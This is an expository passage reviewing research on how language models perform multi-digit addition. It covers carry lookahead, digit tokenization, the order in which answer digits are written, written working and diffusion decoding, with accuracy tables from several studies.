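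The researchers arrived at this rule with *probes*, small classifiers that try to predict a value from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on 4,500 sums and tested them on 500, using the activity just before the model wrote the first digit. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the probes could predict the first digit well and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit was below 24% at every layer, compared with 10% for guessing. In Llama-3, which writes all three digits as one token, the probes could predict all three.

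The model may still use the units column even though the probes did poorly on the units digit. The units column affects the first digit of the answer only through whether it produces a carry, and a model could encode that without encoding the units digit itself. The probes were also linear, so they could have missed information stored in a more complicated form.

The accuracy figures give a more direct test, but the published prediction needs a correction. With two numbers, a column sum can take 19 values, from 0 to 18, and the rule has to flip a coin only when the sum is 9. Baeumel and colleagues weight all 19 values equally and get (18 + 0.5) / 19 = 97.4% for the first digit. But the values are not equally likely, since ten of the 100 pairs of digits sum to 9 and only one sums to 0. The rule should therefore flip a coin on 10% of random addition problems and be right on about 95% overall.

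The same applies to adding four numbers. Nine of the 37 possible column sums, those ending in 7, 8 or 9, leave the carry uncertain. These sums occur in 30% of random columns, so the predicted accuracy should be 85%, not the 87.8% that comes from treating all 37 sums as equally likely. The table compares the predictions with the measured accuracy on the hundreds digit. Where a cell has two figures, the second is for prompts that included one solved example.

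| Numbers added | Rule, equal weights | Rule, true frequencies | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6%, 97.5% | 97.1%, 98.0% |
| Four | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2%, 81.4% | 83.4%, 90.7% |

When the model adds two numbers, the hundreds digit is the first one it writes. A sum of four numbers nearly always runs into the thousands, so the hundreds digit comes second, but the rule makes the same prediction for it. Baeumel and colleagues plot the first-digit results for sums of two to eleven numbers and report that the rule predicts them well.

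The close agreement between 97.4% and the measured figures for two numbers is partly a coincidence. Three of the four measurements are too high to match the corrected figure of 95%, so those models must have got well over half of the ambiguous sums right, as they did in the targeted groups where the tens digits summed to 9. They seem to have some information about the units column, though not enough to be reliable.

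The drop with four numbers also depends more on guessing at random between possible carries than on looking only one column ahead. Large and small carries from the units column are not equally likely. If the tens digits sum to 17, for example, only a carry of 3 from the units would change the carry into the hundreds column, and four random units digits produce a 3 about 2% of the time. A model that looked one column ahead and always chose the likelier carry would be right on about 95% of four-number sums, nearly the same as with two numbers. Mistral and Gemma did much worse.

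The models also made many errors on the units digit, which needs no lookahead because no carry enters its column. Without a solved example, Mistral got this digit right in 64% of four-number sums and Gemma in 58%. The rule does not explain these mistakes. The models may have just added the four digits incorrectly, or the wrong digits already in the answer may have contributed.

### Digits in groups of three

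So far we have treated addition one column at a time, but many models read and write several digits at once. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) studied the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available in 2023, which split a number into groups of three digits from the left. The number 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. With commas, 8,302,080 splits into 8, 302 and 080, and these groups line up with those of the other number and the answer.

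With eight solved examples in the prompt, adding commas to seven- to nine-digit numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators worked about as well, so the gain is unlikely to come only from familiarity with commas. Adding extra tokens without changing how the digits were grouped did not help.

When numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of sums right if the answer had more digits than either number being added, as in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. In almost every wrong answer, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong, often by more than one. The fourth digit begins the answer's second token, where the answer's digit groups no longer line up with those of the question. Missed carries don't seem to explain these errors, since a missed carry would put the digit off by exactly one, and the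 number of carries made no clear difference to accuracy.

The remaining mistakes look like missed carries. With commas, GPT-3.5 got 25 of 1,300 sums wrong, and in 24 of them the last digit of a token was off by one. The model produces a token's three digits together, so carries between them happen within a single step. But the last digit may need a carry from the next token, which the model has not written yet.

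Llama-3 showed the same weakness when Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums, which it answers in two tokens. Its accuracy on the last digit of the first token fell sharply when a carry started in the tens column and passed through a hundreds column whose digits summed to 9. Grouping digits into tokens therefore moves the problem to the boundary between tokens and makes it rarer, but the model still has to choose that digit before it generates the ones to its right.

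GPT-3.5 also did better when the solved examples showed it how to rewrite the addition problem with commas before answering. It then did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. Using commas only in the answer helped much less, so the model needed them in the question too.

The effect was weaker in a later version of GPT-4 but persisted in GPT-5. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, especially for long numbers. Numbers of those lengths split evenly into three-digit groups, while a 76-digit number leaves one digit over at the end. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also made misalignment errors in a pattern that repeated every three digits, and their most common shift was three places, the width of one token. The Gemini models and Gemma, which appear to read digits one by one, most often shifted by one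 place and showed no such pattern.

The models that read digits one at a time made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may reduce that risk, as long as they are all the same size.

### Newer models, written working and code

Chatbots from the second half of 2026 are far better at this task. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten models on October 31, giving each 20 sums at each of five lengths, from 10 to 1,000 digits. He asked for the exact integer and allowed up to 32,768 tokens for working, including hidden reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon made no mistakes on numbers of up to 100 digits. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 20 for these three and for two open models.

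| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 |

With 20 sums per length, small differences mean little. A model that fails on one sum in ten would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time. At 1,000 digits, eight of Gemini's eleven failures and 17 of DeepSeek's 18 happened because the model ran out of tokens before it finished, rather than because of an arithmetic error.

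The seven wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete and looked like any other answer. They differed from the true sum in anywhere from 1 to 637 digits, so both small local slips and widespread errors still occur. Dropping one digit partway through a long number would cause a widespread error, because every later digit would then be out of place. Mohsenvand does not sort the mistakes by type, so it is unclear whether close carries are still the main source of the small ones.

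Newer models do better than the ones Bie and colleagues tested for at least two reasons. They are better models, and they were also free to write out their working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared answering directly with working step by step in a single small model, Olmo-3-7B. On sums of two, four and six digits, the finished version got 86.9% right when it gave only the answer and 93.1% when it worked step by step. An earlier version from the same training process showed no significant gain from working step by step, and another version did slightly worse, though not significantly.

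These figures cover only the 291 of 384 sums on which the finished version completed both kinds of reply. On six-digit sums it completed both for only 63 of 128, because its written working often never ended. Written working can therefore replace wrong answers with unfinished replies. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in Mohsenvand's comparison, is an extreme case. With step-by-step reasoning it ran out of tokens on 217 of 220 problems, which included multiplications as well as sums. It got 3 right that way and 23 when it answered directly.

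Letting a chatbot run code prevents most errors in long addition. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run programs, it usually wrote a short Python script. Its few errors came from sums where it didn't run code or miscopied the result.

Mohsenvand's own system splits the work between a conventional program and a specially trained version of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The program shows the model one column at a time, starting from the right, together with the carry. The model outputs the column's sum, and the program writes it down. Only 242 different inputs are possible, and the model handles all of them correctly, which guarantees that it also gets longer sums right as long as the program works properly. The system answered all 100 sums exactly, while the same model without the special training got none of them right.

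### Where an error is and what caused it

Counts of wrong answers show where errors occur but not why, and close carries have at least two candidate explanations. One is the short lookahead. The other comes from *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. It argues that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. The exact quantity is the digit sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus that of the column after it divided by 100, and so on. For the first digit of 147 + 255, it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 293, it is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, so the carry is also 1. An estimate that is 0.03 too low would lose the carry in the first sum but not in the second.

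This closely fits the errors that Bie and colleagues counted. In a sum of two numbers, a column that totals 9 gives a value between 0.9 and 1.0, and one that totals 10 gives a value between 1.0 and 1.1. Close carries are therefore exactly the cases within 0.1 of 1.0, where the carry changes. Separate random noise at each column would also explain why the errors look independent.

The two explanations differ on columns whose digits sum to exactly 10 without help from a carry. Under the lookahead rule these are easy, because the column carries whatever happens to its right. Under the noise account they are as risky as a 9 that receives a carry, since both give a value just above 1. The experiments with Mistral and Gemma favour the lookahead rule. One of the five groups of 100 sums contained only sums in which the tens column carried by itself. If the researchers drew them at random, the tens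 digits summed to exactly 10 in about 20 of them. Mistral made no mistakes on the first digit in that group and Gemma made one. Qwen3-4B and the large chatbots may behave differently. For Claude or GPT-5, splitting the close-carry errors by whether the digits themselves summed to 9 would be a simple test.

Random sums also rarely contain the hardest cases. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. The models then answered every test sum correctly, 100 at each length up to 30 digits, without writing out any steps. Errors are therefore avoidable at these lengths even when a model writes the answer directly. However, the agent's reports describe a weak spot where five to eight columns in a row each sum to 9. A test of 3,000 such random sums contains, on average, only about 0.3 with a run of even five,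 so a perfect score is almost no evidence of how the models handle long carry chains.

Long carry chains are not always hard. In Dalton's tests, accuracy was highest (97% to 100%) on sums in which a carry ran through every digit. It was lowest (66% to 74%) on sums with digits that suggested carries but no long chain. The test set included 9999 + 1, which also appears in the model's training data, so familiar patterns may explain part of the difference.

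Besides counting errors, Dalton tried to change the carries inside Olmo-3-7B. Probes could read the carries from the model's internal activity. Dalton then replaced part of that activity with activity from a matched sum with the opposite carry. If the model used this information as expected, one digit of the answer should change by one and the rest should stay the same. With the more flexible of two methods, this happened in 12.5% of 64 cases for the finished model and 1.6% for the earliest version. With the simpler method, it never happened. The model may store carries in a more spread-out form than these methods can change, or it may not rely on the carries that the probes found.

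## Training the same model to answer in different orders

All the wrong answers in the long-addition tests came from models that write left to right, so those tests can't show how much the order contributes to the errors. One way to measure this is to train the same model several times on the same problems, changing only the order in which it writes the answer.

### Writing the units first

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, taught addition and subtraction to T5, a Google language model already trained on ordinary text. They used four sizes of the model, from 60 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and labeled each digit with its place value. Some models learned to write the answer from the highest digit down and others from the units up. The researchers thought starting from the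 units might be easier to learn, because each digit then depends only on its own column and the carry from the column before.

Reversing the answers did not consistently improve accuracy in this work, though Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that reversal helps. With training and test numbers of up to 60 digits, every model got at least 99.8% of addition problems right in both orders. In subtraction, the smallest model did better with reversed answers (93.4% against 83.0%), but the 770-million-parameter model did worse (94.7% against 98.2%).

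The usual order did better on numbers longer than those in training. After training on up to 50 digits, the 220-million-parameter model got 86.2% of 60-digit sums right in the usual order and none in reverse. New training data could change these figures by 20 to 40 percentage points. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with the units digit may tend to stop at the greatest length in its training data, while one that starts with the highest digit has to determine the length first.

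Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* that a model learned addition faster when it wrote the digits of the answer in reverse. They trained transformers with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits. The model that learned to write 128 + 367 = 495 got 87.18% of new sums right, and the one that learned to write the answer as 594 got 99.97%. The model that wrote reversed answers went from failing to near-perfect accuracy between about 1,000 and 4,000 examples, while the other levelled off a little above 85%. As the numbers grew to five, seven and ten digits, the models needed more and more examples to learn the usual order, but about the same number to learn the reversed order.

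A short lookahead would explain most of the shortfall in the usual order. A model that follows the lookahead rule of Baeumel and colleagues predicts a carry correctly about 95% of the time. In a three-digit sum, it can get two carries wrong, the one out of the hundreds and the one out of the tens, so it gets about 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% of answers right.

The two models in this comparison differed in more than digit order. Lee and colleagues put a dollar sign at the start and end of each reversed example but not of the ordinary ones. The sign was a substitute for padding numbers to a fixed length, which they had found helped both orders. This flaw probably matters little, because Yang and colleagues padded all their answers to the same length and still found a gap of about the same size.

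Reversal helped less reliably in models already trained on a lot of ordinary arithmetic. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-3 on 1,000 examples per task. For the largest version, reversing the answers raised addition accuracy from 34% to 80.9% but lowered subtraction accuracy from 84.8% to 66.0%. They suspect that the model had to unlearn the usual way of writing numbers.

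### How a wrong digit spreads in a reversed answer

Lee and colleagues prove that an algorithm that writes the units digit first needs only the current column and the carry from the previous one at each step. But the model writes only the answer, so it has to compute each carry from the text so far.

With two numbers, it is easy to work out the carries from the digits already written. A column produced a carry exactly when the digit written there is smaller than the sum of the column's two digits. For 147 + 255, the model first writes 2 for the units. Since 2 is smaller than 7 + 5 = 12, there was a carry. It then writes 0 for the tens. Since 0 is smaller than 4 + 5 = 9, there was another carry, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

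The same shortcut lets a wrong digit spread. If the model writes 9 for the tens digit instead of 0, the comparison gives no carry, because 9 is not smaller than 9. The model then wrongly writes 3 for the hundreds digit, giving 392.

Lee and colleagues tested how much their trained models rely on the digits already written. They changed the first two digits written in a three-digit answer and checked the third, which is the units digit in the usual order and the hundreds digit in reverse.

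| Change to the first two digits | Usual order: units digit correct | Reversed order: hundreds digit correct |
|---|---|---|
| Second digit off by one | 99.85% | 90.47% |
| Random wrong digits | 49.88% | 81.26% |

This is direct evidence that early errors spread, because the question stayed the same and only the prefix changed. In the reversed order, every wrong hundreds digit was off by one, the error a misread carry would produce.

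The size of the drop suggests that the reversed model uses the written digit only some of the time. On random sums, a model that always used the comparison above would get the hundreds digit right about 78% of the time after an off-by-one change and about 70% after random digits. A model that used the written digit only when the two question digits sum to 9 would get about 92% and 94%. In both cases, the measured accuracy falls between the two models' figures.

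Missing a carry puts a digit off by one, so the first row of the table is closest to the mistakes models actually make. Such a mistake spread about one time in ten in reversed answers and almost never in ordinary ones. But the test was easier for the usual order, because the units digit needs no carry and can be worked out without the wrong tens digit. The test does not show whether a wrong hundreds digit leads a left-to-right model to write a wrong tens digit, as it might in 392. Random wrong digits did much more damage in the usual order, where they made the units digit wrong half the time even though it does not depend on them.

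### Twenty-four orders for four digits

Yang and colleagues tried all 24 possible orders of the answer's digits in three-digit addition. They did the same for five other kinds of arithmetic, which had between 6 and 720 orders depending on the length of the answer. They used small models, with about 2.7 million parameters, and averaged the results over three runs.

The researchers compared four answer orders: left to right, reversed, one picked by a rule based on mutual information, and the best one found by trying them all. In one task, an old puzzle, the model gets the number of heads and legs in a group of chickens and rabbits and has to say how many there are of each. The table also shows two later experiments with larger models and with labels.

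| Task | Left to right | Reversed | Mutual-information rule | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 85.09% | 99.99% | 97.46% | 99.99% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 70.15% | 95.35% | 97.38% | 98.22% |
| Chickens and rabbits | 34.92% | 45.04% | 89.48% | 92.12% |
| Average of all six arithmetic tasks | 74.84% | 86.29% | 94.96% | 97.33% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, average of five tasks | 92.2% | 95.0% | 96.0% | not tested |
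| Four labels per text, average of seven tests | 82.25% | 81.36% | 83.40% | 84.27% |

Answering left to right was the worst choice on all six arithmetic tasks, and on multiplication it ranked 20th out of 24. The mutual-information rule's advantage over plain reversal comes mostly from the puzzle. Without the puzzle, reversal averages 94.5% and the rule averages 96.1%.

The puzzle allows at most 99 legs, so there are only 650 combinations of chickens and rabbits. If the researchers used each combination once and held back a tenth for testing, as they did for the other tasks, the test had about 65 puzzles, and each counted for about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. A gap of 44 points is far too large to be due to chance. The best order writes the units digits of both counts before either tens digit, while simple reversal writes the whole rabbit count before the chicken count.

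The gaps shrank when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on mathematics. Answering left to right, it averaged 92.2% overall and scored 99.3% on addition. The one-point difference between reversal and the rule is hard to interpret, because the two methods' scores differed by 0.6 points even on the two of five tasks where they used the same digit order. The researchers trained on all the tasks together, so that difference could come from chance or from the orders used in the other tasks.

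None of the three orders solved long multiplication. The researchers had the same Qwen model multiply two numbers of three to eight digits, with 100,000 examples for each length. The rule's order was more accurate than the other two on shorter numbers, but accuracy fell steeply in all three as the numbers got longer and collapsed for the longest.

Yang and colleagues motivate this work partly by the risk that early errors spread, but they scored only whole answers and did not compare the error rate after a wrong digit with the rate after a correct one. As with addition alone, the results are evidence that answer order affects training, possibly combined with premature commitment, but not that errors propagate.

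### How the mutual-information rule picks an order

The mutual information between two quantities measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. For the question S and one position t in the answer, it is

MI(S; t) = sum over all pairs of P(s, t) × log( P(s, t) / (P(s) × P(t)) )

Here P(s, t) is how often question s and digit t occur together in the training data, and P(s) and P(t) are how often each occurs overall. The rule puts the answer position with the highest value first, adds its digit to the question, and repeats this for the remaining positions. Yang and colleagues explain this with the sums 12 + 34 = 046, 55 + 66 = 121 and 07 + 08 = 015. They list the terms to add up but don't compute them.

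Each question appears once and determines every digit of its answer, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the digit, which measures how varied its values are. The first digits are 0, 1 and 0, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. The second digits (4, 2 and 1) and the third digits (6, 1 and 5) each have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The rule therefore puts the first digit last and can't choose between the other two.

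The same holds for arithmetic in general. The question already determines every digit of the answer, so adding a chosen digit to it changes nothing. The rule therefore sorts positions by how varied their digits are, without taking account of dependencies such as carries. If three-digit addition covers all pairs from 000 to 999, the last three digits of the answer take every value equally often and tie at 3.32 bits each. The first digit is only 0 or 1 and has about one bit, so the rule puts it last. Tiny differences in the training sample, or the program's way of breaking ties, decide the order of the rest. That would explain why the rule did worse than full reversal on addition.

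The rule probably works well in arithmetic because the leading digit of an answer often varies the least and depends the most on other digits. But a digit that varies little can also be easy to predict. The logarithms of four-digit numbers mostly begin with 3, and the greatest common divisor of two three-digit numbers almost always has 0 as its hundreds digit. The rule put this digit last in both tasks, but the best order put it first. Writing it first scored 98.21% against 96.63% on logarithms, and 95.80% against 92.59% on divisors. These results fit Zhang and colleagues' easy-first idea better than they fit the rule.

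### Labels and ordinary text

Yang and colleagues also trained models to decide which of four labels apply to a text. They used English online comments with labels such as "insult" and "obscene", abstracts of scientific papers, and Reddit comments with labels for emotions. Only the order of the four yes-or-no decisions changed between versions. Averaged over seven combinations of model and dataset, the best order beat left to right by two points, and the reversed order did slightly worse than left to right.

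Some of this small gap may be luck, because the best-order figure is the highest of 24 results. For GPT-2, the smallest model, the best order beat left to right by 0.2 to 0.6 points on the three datasets. The comment test had 1,044 comments with four decisions each, so a half-point difference is about as large as ordinary sampling error.

Order made more difference in the larger models, Llama and Qwen, which may not have finished learning. Yang and colleagues trained them with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) one-hundredth of GPT-2's. Even with their best orders, these models scored only 74% to 86% on the English comments, while GPT-2 reached 88.6%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had the lowest scores, the best order beat left to right by 6.4 points. These results are consistent with order mainly affecting how fast a model learns, but checking this would require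 a test with longer training.

The researchers repeated the test on the comments after translating them into Chinese with Google Translate. The averages were 74.16% for left to right, 72.86% for reversal and 76.34% for the rule. If each comment appears only once, the rule again just sorts labels by variety, so the label with a frequency closest to 50% comes first. The rule doesn't account for whether one label helps predict another, which is the main concern in work on classifier chains.

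Ordinary sentences have too many possible orders to test, so Yang and colleagues copied just one word from each sentence to the front, between two special markers, and left the rest of the sentence in its normal order. They chose the word using mutual information estimated from pairs of neighbouring words. They then continued training GPT-2 and the smallest Llama-3.2 model on Wikipedia articles changed in this way.

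The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. GPT-2's perplexity fell from 18.98 with unchanged text to 14.59, and Llama's from 8.19 to 6.95. But the copied word came from the true sentence and stayed in the prefix while the model predicted the rest. A model that has just read "submarine" will predict "torpedo" more easily, whatever it learned in training. The researchers left the markers, the chosen words and the token after each out of the score, so the model got this hint while the score omitted the chain-rule factor for the chosen word.

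The hint is large enough to account for the whole gain. The fall in perplexity from 18.98 to 14.59 saves about 0.38 bits per token, or 9.5 bits in a sentence of 25 tokens, while specifying a token picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes 15.6 bits. Two simpler ways of choosing the word also beat unchanged text, as we would expect if a good hint is what matters. Choosing words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere gave 16.28, and choosing the word most likely to follow the earlier text gave 15.60. A fair test would count the bits needed to predict the copied word, or have the model write that word itself.

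The summarization test comes closer to this because the model had to produce the first word of each summary sentence itself, without a hint from the true summary. Yang and colleagues trained the Llama model on BBC news articles and their summaries, with a word copied to the front of each sentence, and removed the copied words from the summaries it wrote. The average overlap with human-written summaries rose from 0.194 to 0.232. The two simpler ways of choosing words scored 0.231, so the benefit seems to come from starting with a prominent word and to depend very little on the mutual-information rule.

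### Learning the highest digits first

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of 10.6-million-parameter transformer that Lee and colleagues used to add four numbers of up to three digits, and tracked the error rate of each digit during training. The thousands digit improved first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, whether the model wrote its answers from left to right, in reverse, or in either of two mixed orders. People learn addition from the units up, and reversal should help most if models do too.

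The left-to-right model also learned faster than the reversed one. It needed about 25,000 training steps to learn the tens digit and about 40,000 to learn the units digit. With two other common methods of encoding token positions, the reversed model had not learned the units digit after more than two million steps.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what a model can learn from one digit of the question at a time. If one of the four numbers has a large hundreds digit, the thousands digit of the answer is likely to be larger. But the fact that one number ends in 7 doesn't help the model predict the last digit of the answer, because the other three numbers make every last digit equally likely. It helps only if the model has also learned how much the column carried. In a sum of two numbers, for example, if one digit is 7 and the column did not carry, the answer digit must be at least 7. On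 this account, the model first learns the rough size of the answer, which then helps it learn the lower digits.

The researchers tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models then failed to learn any of the lower digits in either order. In the reversed order, the model writes the thousands digit last, so an error there can't have spread to the other digits during generation. The random digit must have affected them through training. Random labels could also have disrupted training in general, so the researchers ran a second test that kept all the digits correct but excluded the thousands digit from the training signal. Accuracy on the lower digits stayed at chance level there too.

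Random hundreds digits did less damage in the usual order. The model still learned the tens and units but took about five times as long (around 125,000 and 200,000 steps). In the reversed order, it struggled with the tens and never learned the units.

The model still learned the higher digits when the units digit in its reversed training answers was replaced with random digits. The written units digit then gave no information about the carry, so the model must have worked out the carries from the question. Reversed models do not seem to need to read carries from their own output, although the test by Lee and colleagues shows that they sometimes do.

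The pattern was the same in models with 20 and 100 million parameters and in Pythia-1B, which had already trained on ordinary text. A model therefore does not learn the digits in the order it writes them. This means a model that does well when writing the digits in reverse may not have learned the school method.

### Why the studies disagree

In their paper on masked diffusion models, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary autoregressive models of several sizes from scratch to add numbers of up to ten digits. They trained separate models to write the answer from the left and from the right. Writing from the right helped the weaker models but made almost no difference to those that were nearly perfect.

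They attribute this to early errors, which do more harm when a model makes many of them. Premature commitment, which would hurt weak models most, fits the result just as well, and whole-answer scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. The test also mixed problem lengths, and only a fifth of its 1,000 problems were full ten-digit additions without special features.

The five studies differ in several ways at once:

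| Study | Numbers added | Model | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nogueira and colleagues | Two, up to 60 digits | 60 million to 3 billion parameters, already trained on text | Up to 12.8 million | No difference at trained lengths |
| Lee and colleagues | Two, up to 3 digits | 10.6 million parameters | 10,000 | Reversed much better |
| Yang and colleagues | Two, 3 digits | About 2.7 million parameters | About 900,000 | Reversed much better |
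| Zhao and colleagues | Four, up to 3 digits | 10.6 million parameters | 1 million | Usual order learned faster |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two, up to 10 digits | Several sizes, trained from scratch | About 12.8 million | Reversed better only in weaker models |

The number of operands is the most likely reason Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result from Lee and colleagues. With two numbers, the units digit is easy to learn because there are only 100 pairs of digits. With four numbers there are 10,000 combinations, and knowing three of the four digits gives no clue to the units digit of the answer. A reversed model has to write this digit first, without any other digit of the answer to help.

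A left-to-right model writes the units digit last, and the digits already written contain a clue to it. If the tens digits of the question add up to 9 and the model has written 0 in the tens place, there was a carry from the units, so they must add up to at least 10. This clue is reliable during training because the earlier digits are always correct, and Zhao and colleagues found this kind of information useful for learning lower digits. The clue may matter less after training. In the test by Lee and colleagues, the left-to-right model still got the units right almost every time when the tens digit was off by one.

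More training and larger models explain much of the rest. The models of Nogueira and colleagues and the larger ones of Zhang and colleagues were trained enough to reach near-perfect accuracy in both directions, so order made almost no difference to their final accuracy. Lee and colleagues used far fewer examples. Yang and colleagues had plenty of examples, but they compared the models when accuracy with the best order had just levelled off. Zhao and colleagues found that digit errors stay high for a long time and then drop suddenly, so two orders can have very different accuracy at one training step and the same accuracy later.

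Reversed models still make mistakes near carries. Zhao and colleagues tested reversed models that were more than 97% accurate on random sums. On sums within 2 of a multiple of 1,000, such as 890 + 109 = 999, the models got 98.03% right when adding two numbers and 95.25% when adding four.

### Written working

A model can also write its working in the order that suits the calculation and then give the answer in the usual order. For 128 + 367, Lee and colleagues had a model write the digit 5 and carry 1, then 9 and carry 0, then 4 and carry 0, and finally 495. Because the carries are in the text, the model doesn't have to work them out before writing the first digit of the answer, or infer them from earlier digits as it would when writing the answer in reverse.

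Including working in the training examples reduced the number needed. The model reached 100% accuracy on three-digit addition with 2,000 examples of short working, while reversed answers needed more than twice as many. With detailed working that spelled out each step, 1,000 examples were enough. But the detailed examples averaged 281 tokens, compared with 64 for short working and 15 for reversed answers. Reversal therefore used the fewest tokens in total, something over 60,000, compared with 128,000 for short working and 281,000 for detailed working.

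The order of steps also matters when a model writes out its working. Lee and colleagues tried two methods for subtraction. One subtracted column by column and dealt with a negative result at the end. The other first decided which number was larger and swapped them if necessary. The second method did considerably worse. Most of its errors came from that first comparison, which depends on the whole question. The later steps were usually correct but could not repair a wrong comparison.

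A model can also be trained to calculate in the same left-to-right order in which it writes. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) turned GASING, an Indonesian method that teaches pupils to calculate from left to right, into step-by-step solutions in Indonesian. They trained a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters on these solutions from scratch, and it got more than 80% of new problems right. To test whether the model used the written steps, they blocked its access to parts of the working and examined its internal activity. They conclude that it first learned to follow the procedure and later learned to produce some intermediate results without calculating them step by step.

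## Changing the order of writing without retraining

When two models train on different writing orders, a gap in accuracy may come from how each one learned rather than from the order in which it writes. Masked diffusion models avoid this problem because they can fill the positions of an answer in any order. Researchers can train such a model once, freeze its weights, and change only which position it fills next.

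### Filling blanks in any order

In training, a program takes a complete text and hides a random share of its tokens, anywhere from none to all. The model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Because the positions of the gaps vary across examples, the training doesn't favour any one writing order.

The model starts with an answer made up only of blanks. At each step it computes probabilities for every blank, a separate rule picks one blank, and the most probable token goes there. That token then helps the model predict the rest. The usual rule, *confidence decoding*, picks the blank whose most probable token has the highest probability. Suppose that for 147 + 255 the model assigns 99% to a 2 in the units place and 70% to a 3 in the hundreds place. It writes the 2 first, and by the time it fills the hundreds place, the tens digit may already be there to show the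 carry. In the standard version, a filled position never changes, so a wrong token stays in the context, as it does in an autoregressive model.

Practical systems fill several blanks per step to save time, which adds another kind of error. If an answer is equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles", filling both words at once produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time, even with perfect probabilities. Zhang and colleagues measured this on artificial sequences in which one bit of every eight had to record whether the other seven added up to an odd number. Filling all eight at once broke the rule in close to half of the blocks, even though the probabilities were exact. An experiment meant to isolate the effect of order therefore has to fill one position at a time.

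### Confidence against units first

In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) ran such a test on addition. They trained a small model (0.35 million parameters) on 20,000 random sums of 32-digit numbers. The model wrote its answers with the highest digit on the left, but it could fill the 33 positions in any order. They compared confidence decoding with filling from the units up, and in both cases the model had to rely on its own earlier digits. They tested both methods on 10,000 ordinary sums and on groups of 500 sums with long carry chains.

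They also trained two versions with methods that bring training closer to confidence decoding. PUMA hides positions in an order based on the model's confidence and fills the others with correct tokens. PAPL hides positions at random but gives extra weight to those where the model already gives the correct token a high probability. The table shows the share of completely correct answers.

| Training method | Ordinary sums, by confidence | Ordinary sums, units first | Chains of 28 or more, by confidence | Chains of 28 or more, units first |
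|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| PUMA | 99.9% | 100% | 90.8% | 100% |
| PAPL | 99.9% | 99.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

With random masking, the loss is small and comes entirely from the order, since the same weights solve every test sum when the digits are written from the units up. PUMA makes the loss more than ten times larger. After PAPL, a better order hardly helps, so that model seems unable to predict the digits even when the lower ones are already in place. The strength of PAPL's extra weight is adjustable, and at a stronger setting the model failed on ordinary sums too.

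Nearly all the mistakes come from one place, the column just to the left of the carry chain. The sum 54447 + 15555 = 70002 is a short example:

- Units: 7 + 5 = 12. Write 2 and carry 1.
- The next three columns each sum to 9, so the carry passes through all of them and each gets a 0.
- First column: 5 + 1 = 6, and the carry makes it 7.

Suppose the model fills the first column while the rest of the answer is blank. If that column is 5 + 1, the digits alone show that it never sends a carry to the left, whatever arrives from the right. When the incoming carry was 1, the models used this outgoing carry of 0 in its place and wrote 6 instead of 7. They made the reverse mistake with digits such as 9 and 5, which always send a carry out. When no carry came in, they wrote 5 instead of 4.

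Kim and No examined 2,281 sums with chains for each model. All 350 failures by the random-masking and PUMA versions included a wrong digit in this column. In 751 of the sums, the PUMA version filled the column before any digit of the chain, each time with the digit that would be correct if the incoming carry matched the outgoing one. It was right 441 times and wrong 310 times, which is not much better than chance, since a carry comes in about half the time when the digits are random. A well-calibrated model would give such a digit a probability of about 50% and leave it for later.

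This mistake is premature commitment, and it need not spread. The 5 + 1 column affects the next column to the left only through its carry, and it produces no carry whether the model wrote 6 or 7.

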